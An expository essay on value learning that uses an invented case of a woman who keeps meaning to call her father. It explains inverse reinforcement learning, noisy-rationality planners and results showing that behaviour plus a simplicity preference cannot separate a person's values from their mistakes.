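# Can a system learn human values from text without imposing its own content on them?

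## What it means to add content to someone's values, and what it means to impose it

Value learning is the task of inferring what people value from evidence about them, so that nobody has to write the values down by hand. A value here is anything a person holds to be worth pursuing, protecting or honouring, whether or not they act on it. The task matters in artificial intelligence because goals that programmers write by hand tend to leave out most of what people care about. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an early proposal to build a recogniser for happy faces and voices, then have a machine bring about as much of what the recogniser detects as possible. The machine would do best on that goal by making huge numbers of animatronic figures with happy faces.

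The evidence of people's values is what they do and what they say. The main method for learning from what they do is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is, and serves as the formal stand-in for values. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car, where the method uses records of human driving to infer how much weight each feature of a driving situation should have in the reward.

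Words are the older way to teach values. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) gives the example of children, who are intelligent agents with values that may differ from their parents' and over whom parents have limited control. Parents cope partly because they can talk to their children. Two kinds of machine also learn from words. A language model learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further to answer people. A reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same comparisons produce different values when the starting models differ.

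That starting point is a prior. A prior is whatever a learner treats as likely before it sees the evidence, including tendencies that come from its design or earlier training.

### Why every learner needs a prior

Suppose a learner has to predict which invitations a certain man will accept. Three yes-or-no facts describe each invitation: whether a friend is going, whether it falls on a weekend, and whether it is nearby. That makes eight kinds of invitation, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds he accepts. After the learner has seen his answers to six kinds, four rules still fit. For each of the two remaining kinds, two of those rules predict yes and two predict no. To predict his answer to either kind, the learner has to treat some of the four rules as likelier than others, and the six answers give it no grounds for doing so.

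The general version is the no-free-lunch theorem. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* states it for any two predictors and any set of training examples. Among the rules that fit those examples, the first predictor does better than the second on unseen cases for as many rules as it does worse. This holds even if the second guesses at random. Learning works in practice because some rules are more likely than others, but a learner has to start with some ranking of how likely they are. The textbook calls this ranking "bias", without implying prejudice.

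Preferring the simplest rule is an incomplete answer, because which rule is simplest depends on the vocabulary. "He accepts when an odd number of the three facts hold" is a clumsy rule in the terms above, but it is as short as a rule can be in a language with one word for "an odd number of these hold". The textbook describes two such vocabularies, each of which covers all eight cases and makes the other's basic terms look complicated. It argues that this need not be alarming, since languages have evolved to be useful and simplicity within them is often a decent guide. That defence is fair where everyone shares the language, but weaker where the learner's words for values differ from the person's.

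With values, moreover, most cases are unseen. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show it, say by running away from one. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he does not know, values the same thing. He explains that people value many things as means to other things, so anyone who values health and not being bitten can be expected to value a room without scorpions. The inference is surely right, but its content came from what de Font-Reaulx already believed about people, and none of it came from the cousin. This is a reason not to treat every addition as a distortion.

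### Ana's twelve Sundays

Every Sunday for twelve weeks, Ana writes "I should call my father". She calls him twice in that time. At least three interpretations of her values fit these facts.

- The delay reading: Ana wants contact with her father and keeps putting it off. The missed calls are lapses.
- The duty reading: Ana does not want contact but feels that she owes it. The two calls are payments on a debt.
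- The ideal reading: Ana wants to be someone who calls her father. What she cares about is the kind of daughter she is, and the conversations matter mainly for that.

All three readings fit the twelve sentences and the two calls, but they differ on the next case. Suppose her father calls first on the thirteenth Sunday. Ana has what she wanted on the delay reading, is excused for a week on the duty reading, and gains little on the ideal reading, because she was not the one who called. The readings also differ on how to help her. An assistant that booked a fixed time for the call would help her a lot on the delay reading, but on the duty reading it would hold her to something she might prefer to be released from. If it sent her father warm messages in her name, it would defeat the purpose on the ideal reading. More than one reading may be true of her at once.

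### Four things a learner adds

To settle on one of these readings, a learner has to bring something to Ana's sentences and calls. It can bring four different things.

One is a general learning bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others whatever the subject. Soares retells an old parable about a classifier that was supposed to find tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the rest on a sunny day. The classifier did very well on the pictures its builders had held back for testing, then poorly on new ones, because it had learned to detect brightness. Detecting tanks and detecting brightness both fitted the original pictures, and the classifier's bias led it to the wrong rule. In Ana's case, a bias of this sort might lead a learner to expect the thirteenth Sunday to resemble the other twelve, even though the bias has nothing to do with fathers.

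Another is a model of how people choose and speak. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Perhaps Ben wants anchovies. Perhaps he wants tuna and thinks the can contains tuna. A learner that already believes Ben hates anchovies will conclude that he made a mistake, and one that assumes people get what they want will conclude the opposite. Ana's silent weeks work the same way. If people generally do what they want, those weeks count heavily against the delay reading; if people procrastinate, they hardly count at all. (The formal versions of such a model put a probability on each choice a person might make.)

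Relying on what people say instead of what they do does not avoid this problem. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses learning a measure of what humans care about from their behaviour, one good enough that a machine could pursue it better than they do. One commenter suggests starting from what people say about how they want their lives to go. The reply is that this also assumes something about human error, because it treats people as possibly mistaken in anything they do but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. That may be a better assumption than most, but it is still an assumption. Ana's "should" shows how much depends on it, since people use the word for both chores and hopes.

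The vocabulary in which a learner names values also limits what it can learn. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, pointed out that a fixed language can make a concept impossible to describe, and so impossible to learn. A learner that has the labels "family" and "duty" but none for being a certain kind of person cannot weigh the ideal reading against the others, because it cannot state it. The choice of labels comes early. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats determining which values are relevant to a decision as a first step.

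Doing without labels also has a drawback. The same paper notes that the rewards machines learn from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values. A bare reward function might give "Ana calls her father" a high number, which is compatible with all three readings. De Font-Reaulx makes a similar complaint using the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. A utility function can record that she values both the vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination because she values being free of flu.

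Human readers also bring a vocabulary. *Modeling Diverse Standpoints in Text Classification* (Fleischmann, Templeton and Boyd-Graber, 2011) argues that the label a reader gives a text is evidence about the reader's standpoint as well as the author's intent. So if three people each label Ana's sentence and a learner trains on the labels, it learns partly about Ana and partly about the people who labeled it.

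The last kind of decision arises when a person's words don't address a question or conflict with other evidence. Ana has written nothing about what she would want if her father fell ill, and her sentences and her phone record already point different ways. A system that has to advise her must still decide. It could ask her, and Soares proposes that a value learner should identify what its data leave open and ask people about it. But he notes that such a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and ask whether happy-looking figures need brains only long after people had lost interest. To ask good questions, the system already needs some sense of what people are likely to care about.

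### When an addition becomes an imposition

Added content is anything in the learned values that comes from the learner and not from the evidence. Imposition is narrower. As this report defines it, a learner imposes content when the addition changes which values the learner attributes to the person, the person does not share the added content, and the person's contrary evidence does not remove it. A learner can impose content without intending to.

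Two notions from the philosophy of language are close to imposition. *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation* describes "interpretative injustice", in which a hearer's prejudicial stereotypes lead the hearer to attribute to a speaker a message the speaker never intended. In its example, a black man in Depression-era Alabama is wrongly suspected of rape, and someone overhears him explain that he was at his accuser's home because she "seemed vulnerable". Given the prejudices of the time, hearers would likely take him to mean that she was an easy target. On this account, a stereotype is prejudicial, roughly, if it does not respond properly to evidence, which is similar to the third condition on imposition. But imposition does not require a stereotype about a social group, and it concerns the values a learner attributes rather than messages.

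In *Interpretive injustice*, Dominik (2025) drops the requirement that the speaker belong to a dominated group. On his account, interpretive injustice occurs whenever someone interprets an utterance through the concepts of a social and linguistic group other than the speaker's, despite relevant differences between the groups. He imagines a religious believer speaking about grace and virtue in a thoroughly secular society. A listener who summarises the speech in secular terms, even with the best intentions, will probably change its content a good deal.

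Dominik's listener commits the injustice even if they would gladly accept a correction. Under the definition used here, that listener has made a mistake but has not imposed anything. This is a real disagreement, and the narrower definition has a drawback, because a misreading can do harm before anyone corrects it. Its advantage is that it separates errors that the person can correct from errors that the person cannot.

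Three cases show how the conditions work. In the first, a translator finds a sentence with no subject in a Japanese letter and supplies "she", because English needs one. Usually this changes nothing about what the writer values, so the first condition isn't met. But if the sentence is about looking after an elderly parent, "I should" and "my brother should" attribute different commitments to the writer. Even then, the translator imposes nothing as long as a correction from the writer, or evidence in the next paragraph of the letter, is enough to change the translation. Listeners constantly fill in missing meaning like this. *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation* lists what they draw on when words leave the meaning open, including a speaker's likely goals, beliefs and background.

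Suppose a biographer reads a modest diary and falsely concludes that its author was consumed by ambition. This changes the values attributed to the diarist, but whether the biographer imposes the ambition depends on how they treat the rest of the evidence. If they would drop the theory after finding a letter in which the diarist turns down a promotion, they have made an ordinary error. If they take the refusal, and every further modest line, as proof of how well the diarist hid the ambition, they are imposing it, because nothing the diarist left behind can count against the theory. If the diarist really was ambitious, the stubborn biographer is right by luck, and the second condition fails because the attribution is true.

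The case of the friend is harder. A woman tells an old friend that he wants to leave his job. He denies it, and she doesn't change her mind. Six months later he resigns and says that she saw it before he did. When he denied it, she looked much like the biographer, because she was attributing a value to him that he disowned. The supposed difference is that he had the value all along, but that is hard to check. His later agreement is some evidence, though weaker than it looks, because her remark may have helped to produce the wish. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* raises the same worry about people's considered goals, which may depend on which convincing moral arguments they happen to hear.

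So the second condition refers to a fact that nobody can simply look up, and a learner cannot certify that it has met the condition. The third is easier to test from outside, by asking whether the friend would give up her view if he thought it over, took a month's leave, and came back still wanting the job. If she would, she was offering a hypothesis about him.

If every addition counts as imposition, then imposition can't be avoided, by the argument about the invitations. Asking whether it can be avoided is then a poor question, because the answer is the same for the translator and the biographer. In the narrower sense, the question is open. An addition may leave the attributed values unchanged, the person may share it, or the system may drop it in light of the person's evidence. Which of these happens can differ between additions within the same system.

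A learner can also meet the third condition even if it readily changes in response to evidence. If two readings predict exactly the same evidence, no evidence of that kind can rule out the wrong one. When the evidence is behaviour alone, a proof shows that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

Ana's case is more hopeful in at least one respect, because she can write something new. Suppose a learner has settled on the duty reading, which is false, and on the thirteenth Sunday she writes that she misses her father. If the learner then gives up the reading, it had added content to her values and was mistaken. If it treats the new sentence as one more thing a dutiful daughter would write, and would treat whatever she wrote next the same way, it has imposed the duty on her.

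## Inferring values from behaviour requires a model of how people choose

Suppose a learner has none of Ana's writing, only her phone record, which shows two calls to her father in twelve Sundays. Inverse reinforcement learning starts by describing her situation in a few fixed terms.

A state is a situation she can be in, such as a Sunday evening when she has not yet called. An action is something she can do in that state, in this case calling or not calling. A transition rule gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a discount rate sets how much less a reward counts for each step she waits for it. Her policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each state.

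Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. The inverse problem is to start from a policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and find which reward functions would make that behaviour likely. The learner therefore needs to know how rewards turn into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner, which includes all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

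### Perfect choosers and noisy ones

The simplest planner always takes the best available action, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes such a planner. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem behind the method. A policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when, in every state, following the policy earns at least as much in the long run as taking any other action once and then returning to it. Each such comparison is a linear inequality on the rewards, so observing someone's behaviour rules out some reward functions but leaves a region of others.

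A reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because under it no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell proposed a rule of thumb for choosing among the reward functions that fit, which is to prefer one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

If the learner assumes that Ana chooses perfectly and treats all twelve Sundays as the same state, it must infer that she finds calling and not calling exactly equally good, because she calls on some Sundays and not on others. It could avoid this odd result by treating the Sundays as different states, but then it would need information about how they differed.

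Most later work lets people make mistakes. In the commonest version, which researchers call noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality, the chance of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action includes its immediate reward and the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to choosing perfectly. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones. With two options and β = 1, a person picks the better one 73% of the time if its value is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its value is higher by 3.

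*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the same idea to whole routes instead of single actions. Many probability distributions over routes would match the drivers' behaviour on average. The method picks the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no route more than the match requires. Under that distribution, a route's probability rises with the exponential of its total reward.

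The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The reward depended on 22 features of a route, such as the type of road and the number of left turns. On held-out trips, the route the model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model based on expected travel times.

Even two noisy planners can assign different probabilities to the same routes. If three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn, Ziebart and colleagues' planner gives each route a probability of one third. A planner that makes a noisy choice at each junction gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others.

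The taxi model succeeded at predicting what drivers do, which is easier than finding out what they value. Ziebart and colleagues note that their best-fitting weights reproduce the drivers' average mix of features, which makes the learner perform as well as the drivers whatever weights the drivers really have. That is enough for a program that imitates good driving. But a learner that reproduced Ana's behaviour would not call her father on five Sundays in six, whether or not she wants to call him.

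### Two calls in twelve Sundays

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge with observed actions to get a probability for each possible reward function. This is an application of Bayes' rule. With the planner written in, the rule is:

P(reward | behaviour, planner) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(reward)

The last term is the learner's prior. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if the person had those values and chose in that way. A reward function alone does not determine the likelihood, because a decisive person and a procrastinator with the same values behave differently.

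Ana's case shows how much this matters. The numbers are an invented illustration. Let u be how much more Ana values calling than not calling, set β to 1, and treat each Sunday as a separate choice. If she is noisily rational, then:

P(call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Ana's two calls in twelve set P(call) to 1/6, so exp(−u) = 5 and u = ln(1/5) = −1.61. Under this model, Ana would rather not call, and the two calls are noise.

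Now suppose that in 80% of weeks Ana puts the matter off and never gets as far as deciding. In the other 20% she decides in the same noisy way as before, so:

P(call) = 0.2 / (1 + exp(−u))

Setting this to 1/6 gives exp(−u) = 0.2, so u = ln 5 ≈ +1.61. Ana now wants to call, and she calls five times out of six when she gets round to deciding.

Both accounts fit the record equally well because each implies a chance of exactly 1/6 that she calls on any given Sunday, and so about a 30% chance of exactly two calls in twelve weeks. Watching her for another ten years at the same rate would not distinguish them. If the learner assigned the second account three times the probability of the first before processing the phone record, it should do the same afterwards.

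Other assumptions about how often she procrastinates give other values, and every row of this table fits the record as well as the rest.

| Share of weeks in which Ana puts off deciding | Value of calling, u |
|---|---|
| None | −1.61 |
| One half | −0.69 |
| Two thirds | 0 |
| 80% | +1.61 |
| 82% | +2.53 |

As the share approaches five sixths, u grows without limit, because Ana would have to call nearly every time she made a decision. So the sign of the value depends entirely on how often she makes a decision, which the phone record does not show.

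### Which ambiguities matter

Some ambiguity in a reward function is harmless. Amin and Singh show that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In Ana's case, doubling β halves u to about −0.8 on the first account and +0.8 on the second, but the sign stays the same, so the choice of β makes no important difference.

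Ambiguity also comes from watching someone in too few settings. Suppose Ana's father and aunt live together. Ana's calls might be for either of them, and seeing whether she still calls on a Sunday when her aunt is away would help to show which. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can freely change how actions lead to outcomes, such as a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze, needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function, up to the harmless rescaling. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment.

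Armstrong and Mindermann treat uncertainty about the planner, meaning how a person turns values into choices, as a separate kind of ambiguity, because watching someone in more settings does not necessarily remove it. Suppose somebody books a fixed time for Ana's call, so she can't put it off. The first account predicts that she will keep one appointment in six, and the second predicts five in six. If she keeps most of them, the second account looks right, but she may find it hard to cancel on people. A planner with that trait fits the kept appointments even if she would rather not call.

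The appointments still tell the learner something if it has reason to think that this trait is rare. That is a belief about planners, however, and the learner needed it before the experiment could count for anything. In Armstrong and Mindermann's formulation, the probability of some behaviour given a reward function is a sum over all possible planners:

P(behaviour | reward) = Σ P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(planner)

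The sum over planners, which are models of how people turn values into choices, is undefined without P(planner), the probability assigned to each one. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that neither more behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations is enough to determine which planner is right.

### Building known biases into the planner

In practice, researchers can draw on what psychologists know about human error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that allows only random mistakes will treat the daily habit as a preference. The paper's model also allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which are inferred together with the person's preferences.

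Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are thirty days further off, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. A "naive" chooser does not foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

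In Evans and colleagues' examples, an agent walks across a grid to find somewhere to eat. Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. Given such a walk, the method works out which combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise would make it likely.

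In their most interesting case, the agent takes three walks, eating donuts on two and at the café on one. Inference without hyperbolic discounting suggests that the agent prefers donuts, but the full model gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café. This is because the agent took Beth's detour on the walk that ended at the café, which is hard to explain unless it was avoiding temptation.

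The researchers then showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% of the judgements favoured the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is hard to tell from an even split. It does suggest that people don't just count choices, since a count would have favoured donuts. The bigger limitation is that the agent was a figure on a grid with no real preferences, so the experiment could test only whether the model agreed with onlookers. Evans and colleagues name finding another standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

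This approach could represent a version of the delay reading, in which a naive Ana plans on Saturday to call her father the next day, but on Sunday finds something more tempting to do. However, the approach can find only the biases that somebody thought to include.

Without a model of how people choose, a system can rule out their true values. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) gives the example of a ship's captain who gets a reward of 10 for reaching port A, 5 for port B and 1 for port C, and who loses 100 for straying into dangerous waters. The best route to A leaves little room for error. The captain is under a heavy mental load and expects to make mistakes, so steers for B.

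An observer who assumes the captain is a perfect planner will look for rewards that make the captain's behaviour optimal. This rules out the captain's true rewards, because a perfect navigator with those rewards would go to A. Watching more voyages does not help. This is worse than Ana's case, where the phone record at least left the truth among the candidates. Çelikok and colleagues propose a method that covers more kinds of decision-makers, including people for whom departing from low-effort habits takes mental effort. In practice, somebody still has to decide which class of reward functions to search.

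### How large an error a wrong planner can cause

Every planner will be wrong in some respect, so it matters which errors are tolerable. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work this out for the standard planners, mainly for a learner with unlimited data. They ask whether the learned reward function still picks out the same best behaviour as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all possible policies in the same order.

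If the learner assumes that people choose perfectly, any error in that assumption can lead it to the wrong reward function. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate much more error. Its reward function still identifies the best behaviour as long as, in every state, the person takes each action at least some of the time and the best action most often. But to get the full ranking of behaviours right, the learner can be wrong only about β, the number that sets how random the person's choices are. The same is true of the maximum-entropy planner and its own randomness parameter.

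Ana's procrastination breaks the condition for noisy rationality. On the second account, calling is the better action, but she calls on only one Sunday in six. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will therefore infer that she would rather not call.

The same paper shows that none of the standard planners is robust to a wrong discount rate or transition rule. With any of them, even if the planner is correct, a reward function learned in one environment may not pick out the right behaviour after the transition rule changes. This is a problem for an assistant, because helping someone often means changing what their actions lead to.

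In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward function, and left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that it might not. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the discount rate or the transition rule is wrong by any amount, however small, a learner with one of the standard planners cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. They note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary a good deal.

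A simplified example shows how a tiny error can do so much damage. Suppose a reward function includes a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it that is equal after discounting. The two cancel, so they don't affect behaviour, and nobody watching the person can tell whether the reward function includes them. If the learner uses a discount rate of 0.90 when the true one is 0.91, they no longer cancel exactly, and one hundredth of the bonus is left over. With a bonus of 1,000, that leaves 10, which is enough to outweigh ordinary rewards of around 1.

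Small errors about the behaviour itself can also matter. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, as it does under noisy rationality, two reward functions can rank policies in nearly opposite ways and still produce nearly the same behaviour. For example, if Ana is almost indifferent between calling and not calling, she calls on 50.25% of Sundays at u = +0.01 and 49.75% at u = −0.01, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the conclusion about which she prefers.

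That example also suggests a reason not to be too alarmed. The distance measure ignores the size of the rewards, so it treats a mistake about someone who barely cares as just as bad as a mistake about someone who cares a great deal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the measure is strict and that weaker guarantees might be possible with another one. Their theorems are also about guarantees, which have to hold for every possible reward function, and do not show how often a learner would go badly wrong with real people. Ana's case does not depend on such extremes, though, because the learner gets the sign wrong by missing a common habit.

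The result about discount rates likewise allows for reward functions with enormous hidden bonuses, and few people are likely to have values like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some reward functions in advance might restore a guarantee, as long as the person's true reward function is not excluded. In an extreme example from their earlier paper, only one transition carries any reward, and a wrong discount rate need not do any harm. But a rule about which reward functions are plausible is itself a prior about what people value.

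## The proof that simplicity cannot tell values from mistakes

A preference for simple explanations is the least partisan prior a learner could adopt. Scientists use the same rule, called Occam's razor, to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, and it assumes nothing about what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner cannot use this rule to separate a person's values from their mistakes. They prove some steps of the argument and only make others plausible, so an objection to one step may succeed without refuting the rest.

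### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann start by assuming that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, which no real learner could know. It therefore predicts each action perfectly and has nothing more to learn from watching. For Ana, this knowledge would be a complete table of what she would do on every possible Sunday, whoever is at home and whatever happened the week before. That table is her policy, π.

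They then describe a person as a pair (p, R), in which the planner p takes in the reward function R and returns a policy. A pair fits the person if:

p(R) = π

The learner knows π and has to work back to p and R.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that returns the policy π for every reward function. With this planner, Ana would spend her Sundays the same way whether she loved talking to her father, dreaded it, or cared only about the number of pigeons on his roof. So even perfect knowledge of her behaviour rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't conclude how things ought to be from how they are without some further assumption.

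An assistant might still hope to act cautiously and avoid the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how little caution can achieve. The regret of a policy σ is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would have earned:

Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R)

V(σ, R) is the expected reward from following σ, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could earn. If the assistant knows nothing about R, then whatever policy σ it follows:

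max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × (max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R))

There is always some reward function under which the assistant's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. This is because every reward function R has an opposite, −R, and a policy's regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst results available under R. At least one of those regrets must therefore be half the gap or more.

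Suppose the assistant can either book Ana's call or leave it, and each option may be worth anything from −1 to 1. Always booking and never booking both risk a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other policy does better. Like the guarantees in Skalse and Abate's work, this bound covers every reward function, including those that no person has.

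### Three pairs that fit and explain nothing

A preference for simple hypotheses does not rule out a planner that ignores its input, although such a planner looks contrived and a preference for simplicity usually weakens results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. By that measure, the planner belongs to one of the simplest pairs available. They describe three such pairs, which they call degenerate.

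| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her, so nothing can help or harm her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wanted every call she made and every call she missed |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She would have been better off doing anything other than what she did |

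In a short talk about the result, Armstrong says that under the greedy pair, every decision anyone makes is the best they could have made.

To see why these pairs are short, suppose that the shortest program for Ana's whole policy is a million bits long. (The numbers are invented.) Applying the planner to the reward function turns any pair that fits her into her policy, and this step might take another 50 bits of program. So a pair that fits must be at least 999,950 bits long, because otherwise the pair and this step would together make a shorter program for the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a short wrapper, say 100 bits, for a total of 1,000,100 bits. That is at most 150 bits longer than the shortest pair that fits.

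Minus signs cause a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then proceeds exactly as p would. It follows that:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose Ana wants to call her father but procrastinates. In the negated pair, she wants not to call him, but her planner reverses that aim and then procrastinates about calling. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the negated one takes about two more minus signs to describe. So even if a learner found the right pair, a pair with exactly opposite values would fit equally well and be about as simple.

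The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that make the same predictions. No experiment can change their relative probability, but this does not matter in practice, because either theory can be used to make predictions. The choice between R and −R matters a great deal, because an assistant has to act on one of them and the best outcome under one is the worst under the other.

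### Proof and conjecture

These pairs provably fit the behaviour, but their simplicity depends on the programming language, just as the simplest rule about invitations depended on the vocabulary. In a language where the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair, the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this. They call a language "c-reasonable" if turning any pair that fits into a degenerate pair, or into its own negative, adds at most c bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair that fits.

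They leave to intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable. But the requirement is modest, because the conversions need only a few operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. Ordinary programming languages do these in a line or two.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence that human error is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this mistake is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

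People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. They conclude that choosing one reasonable pair takes a lot of information that the behaviour does not contain.

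This is the weakest part of the argument. If a brain contains something like a set of wants and something like a planning process, the shortest program for the person's behaviour might have to include both, however long their descriptions are. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they would contain it. The evidence about chocolate and cultural differences does not rule this out.

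Even so, the true pair would be only slightly simpler. A small difference can matter a lot, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. But another reasonable language could remove or reverse a gap of that size, and the choice between R and −R would then depend on who picked the language.

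Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent pair still scores well because it runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also score well if the planner can read the reward function's program and not just its outputs. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, whose planners are very simple. Limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero everywhere. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others could still pass.

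### A machine with three buttons

The problem can arise even when nothing is hidden, so looking inside a person's head might not solve it. In an online post, Armstrong describes a machine, H, whose entire program is known. H can press two buttons, B0 and B1, and an outsider can press a third, X. H begins by pressing B0 over and over. Each time the outsider presses X, H switches to the other button. After a large number of turns, it shuts down. At least three reward functions fit this program.

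- The reward is the number of times H presses B0. In this case X is like coercive brain surgery, which makes H act against its values.
- The reward is the number of times H presses B1. Here X is like a release from annoying social obligations.
- The reward counts presses of B0 after an even number of presses of X, and presses of B1 after an odd number. X then changes what H enjoys, and H is rational throughout.

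Reading the code again will not decide between these accounts, yet they disagree about whether pressing X harms H, frees it or does neither.

One commenter objects that Armstrong left out information that would settle the question. With a living creature, one could check whether pressing X lowers its evolutionary fitness, and count X as damage if so. But this test assumes that creatures value whatever promotes their fitness, and people's use of contraception is a reason to doubt that. A better objection is that H is too simple to value anything, so the example shows that a complete program can leave values undetermined, but not that a human brain would.

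### Kasparov did not want to lose

The negated pair sounds absurd when applied to a real person. In 1997 the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a rematch against IBM's computer Deep Blue. In one pair, he tries to win and falls short. The negated pair produces the same games by combining an aim to lose with a planner that reverses this aim before choosing a move. But he plainly wasn't trying to lose, since a player of his strength could have done that by giving away his queen in the opening. Kasparov (2017), in *Garry Kasparov: There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, recalls that he "licked [his] wounds" afterwards.

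This is surely right about Kasparov, but the point about the queen depends on more than his behaviour, because it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The negated planner describes someone who is extraordinarily bad at it, and no record of chess moves can rule out such people. His remark about his wounds doesn't help either if it is only more behaviour, because the negated pair fits everything he does, including what he writes. Observers reject that pair because of what they already believe about people.

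Whether people see a lost game as a mistake or a plan depends partly on which motives they find plausible. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov describes an earlier event at which he won all 32 of his games against chess computers. In one game, he got into trouble against a model named after him. He worried that if he failed to win, people would say he had thrown the game to get publicity for the company.

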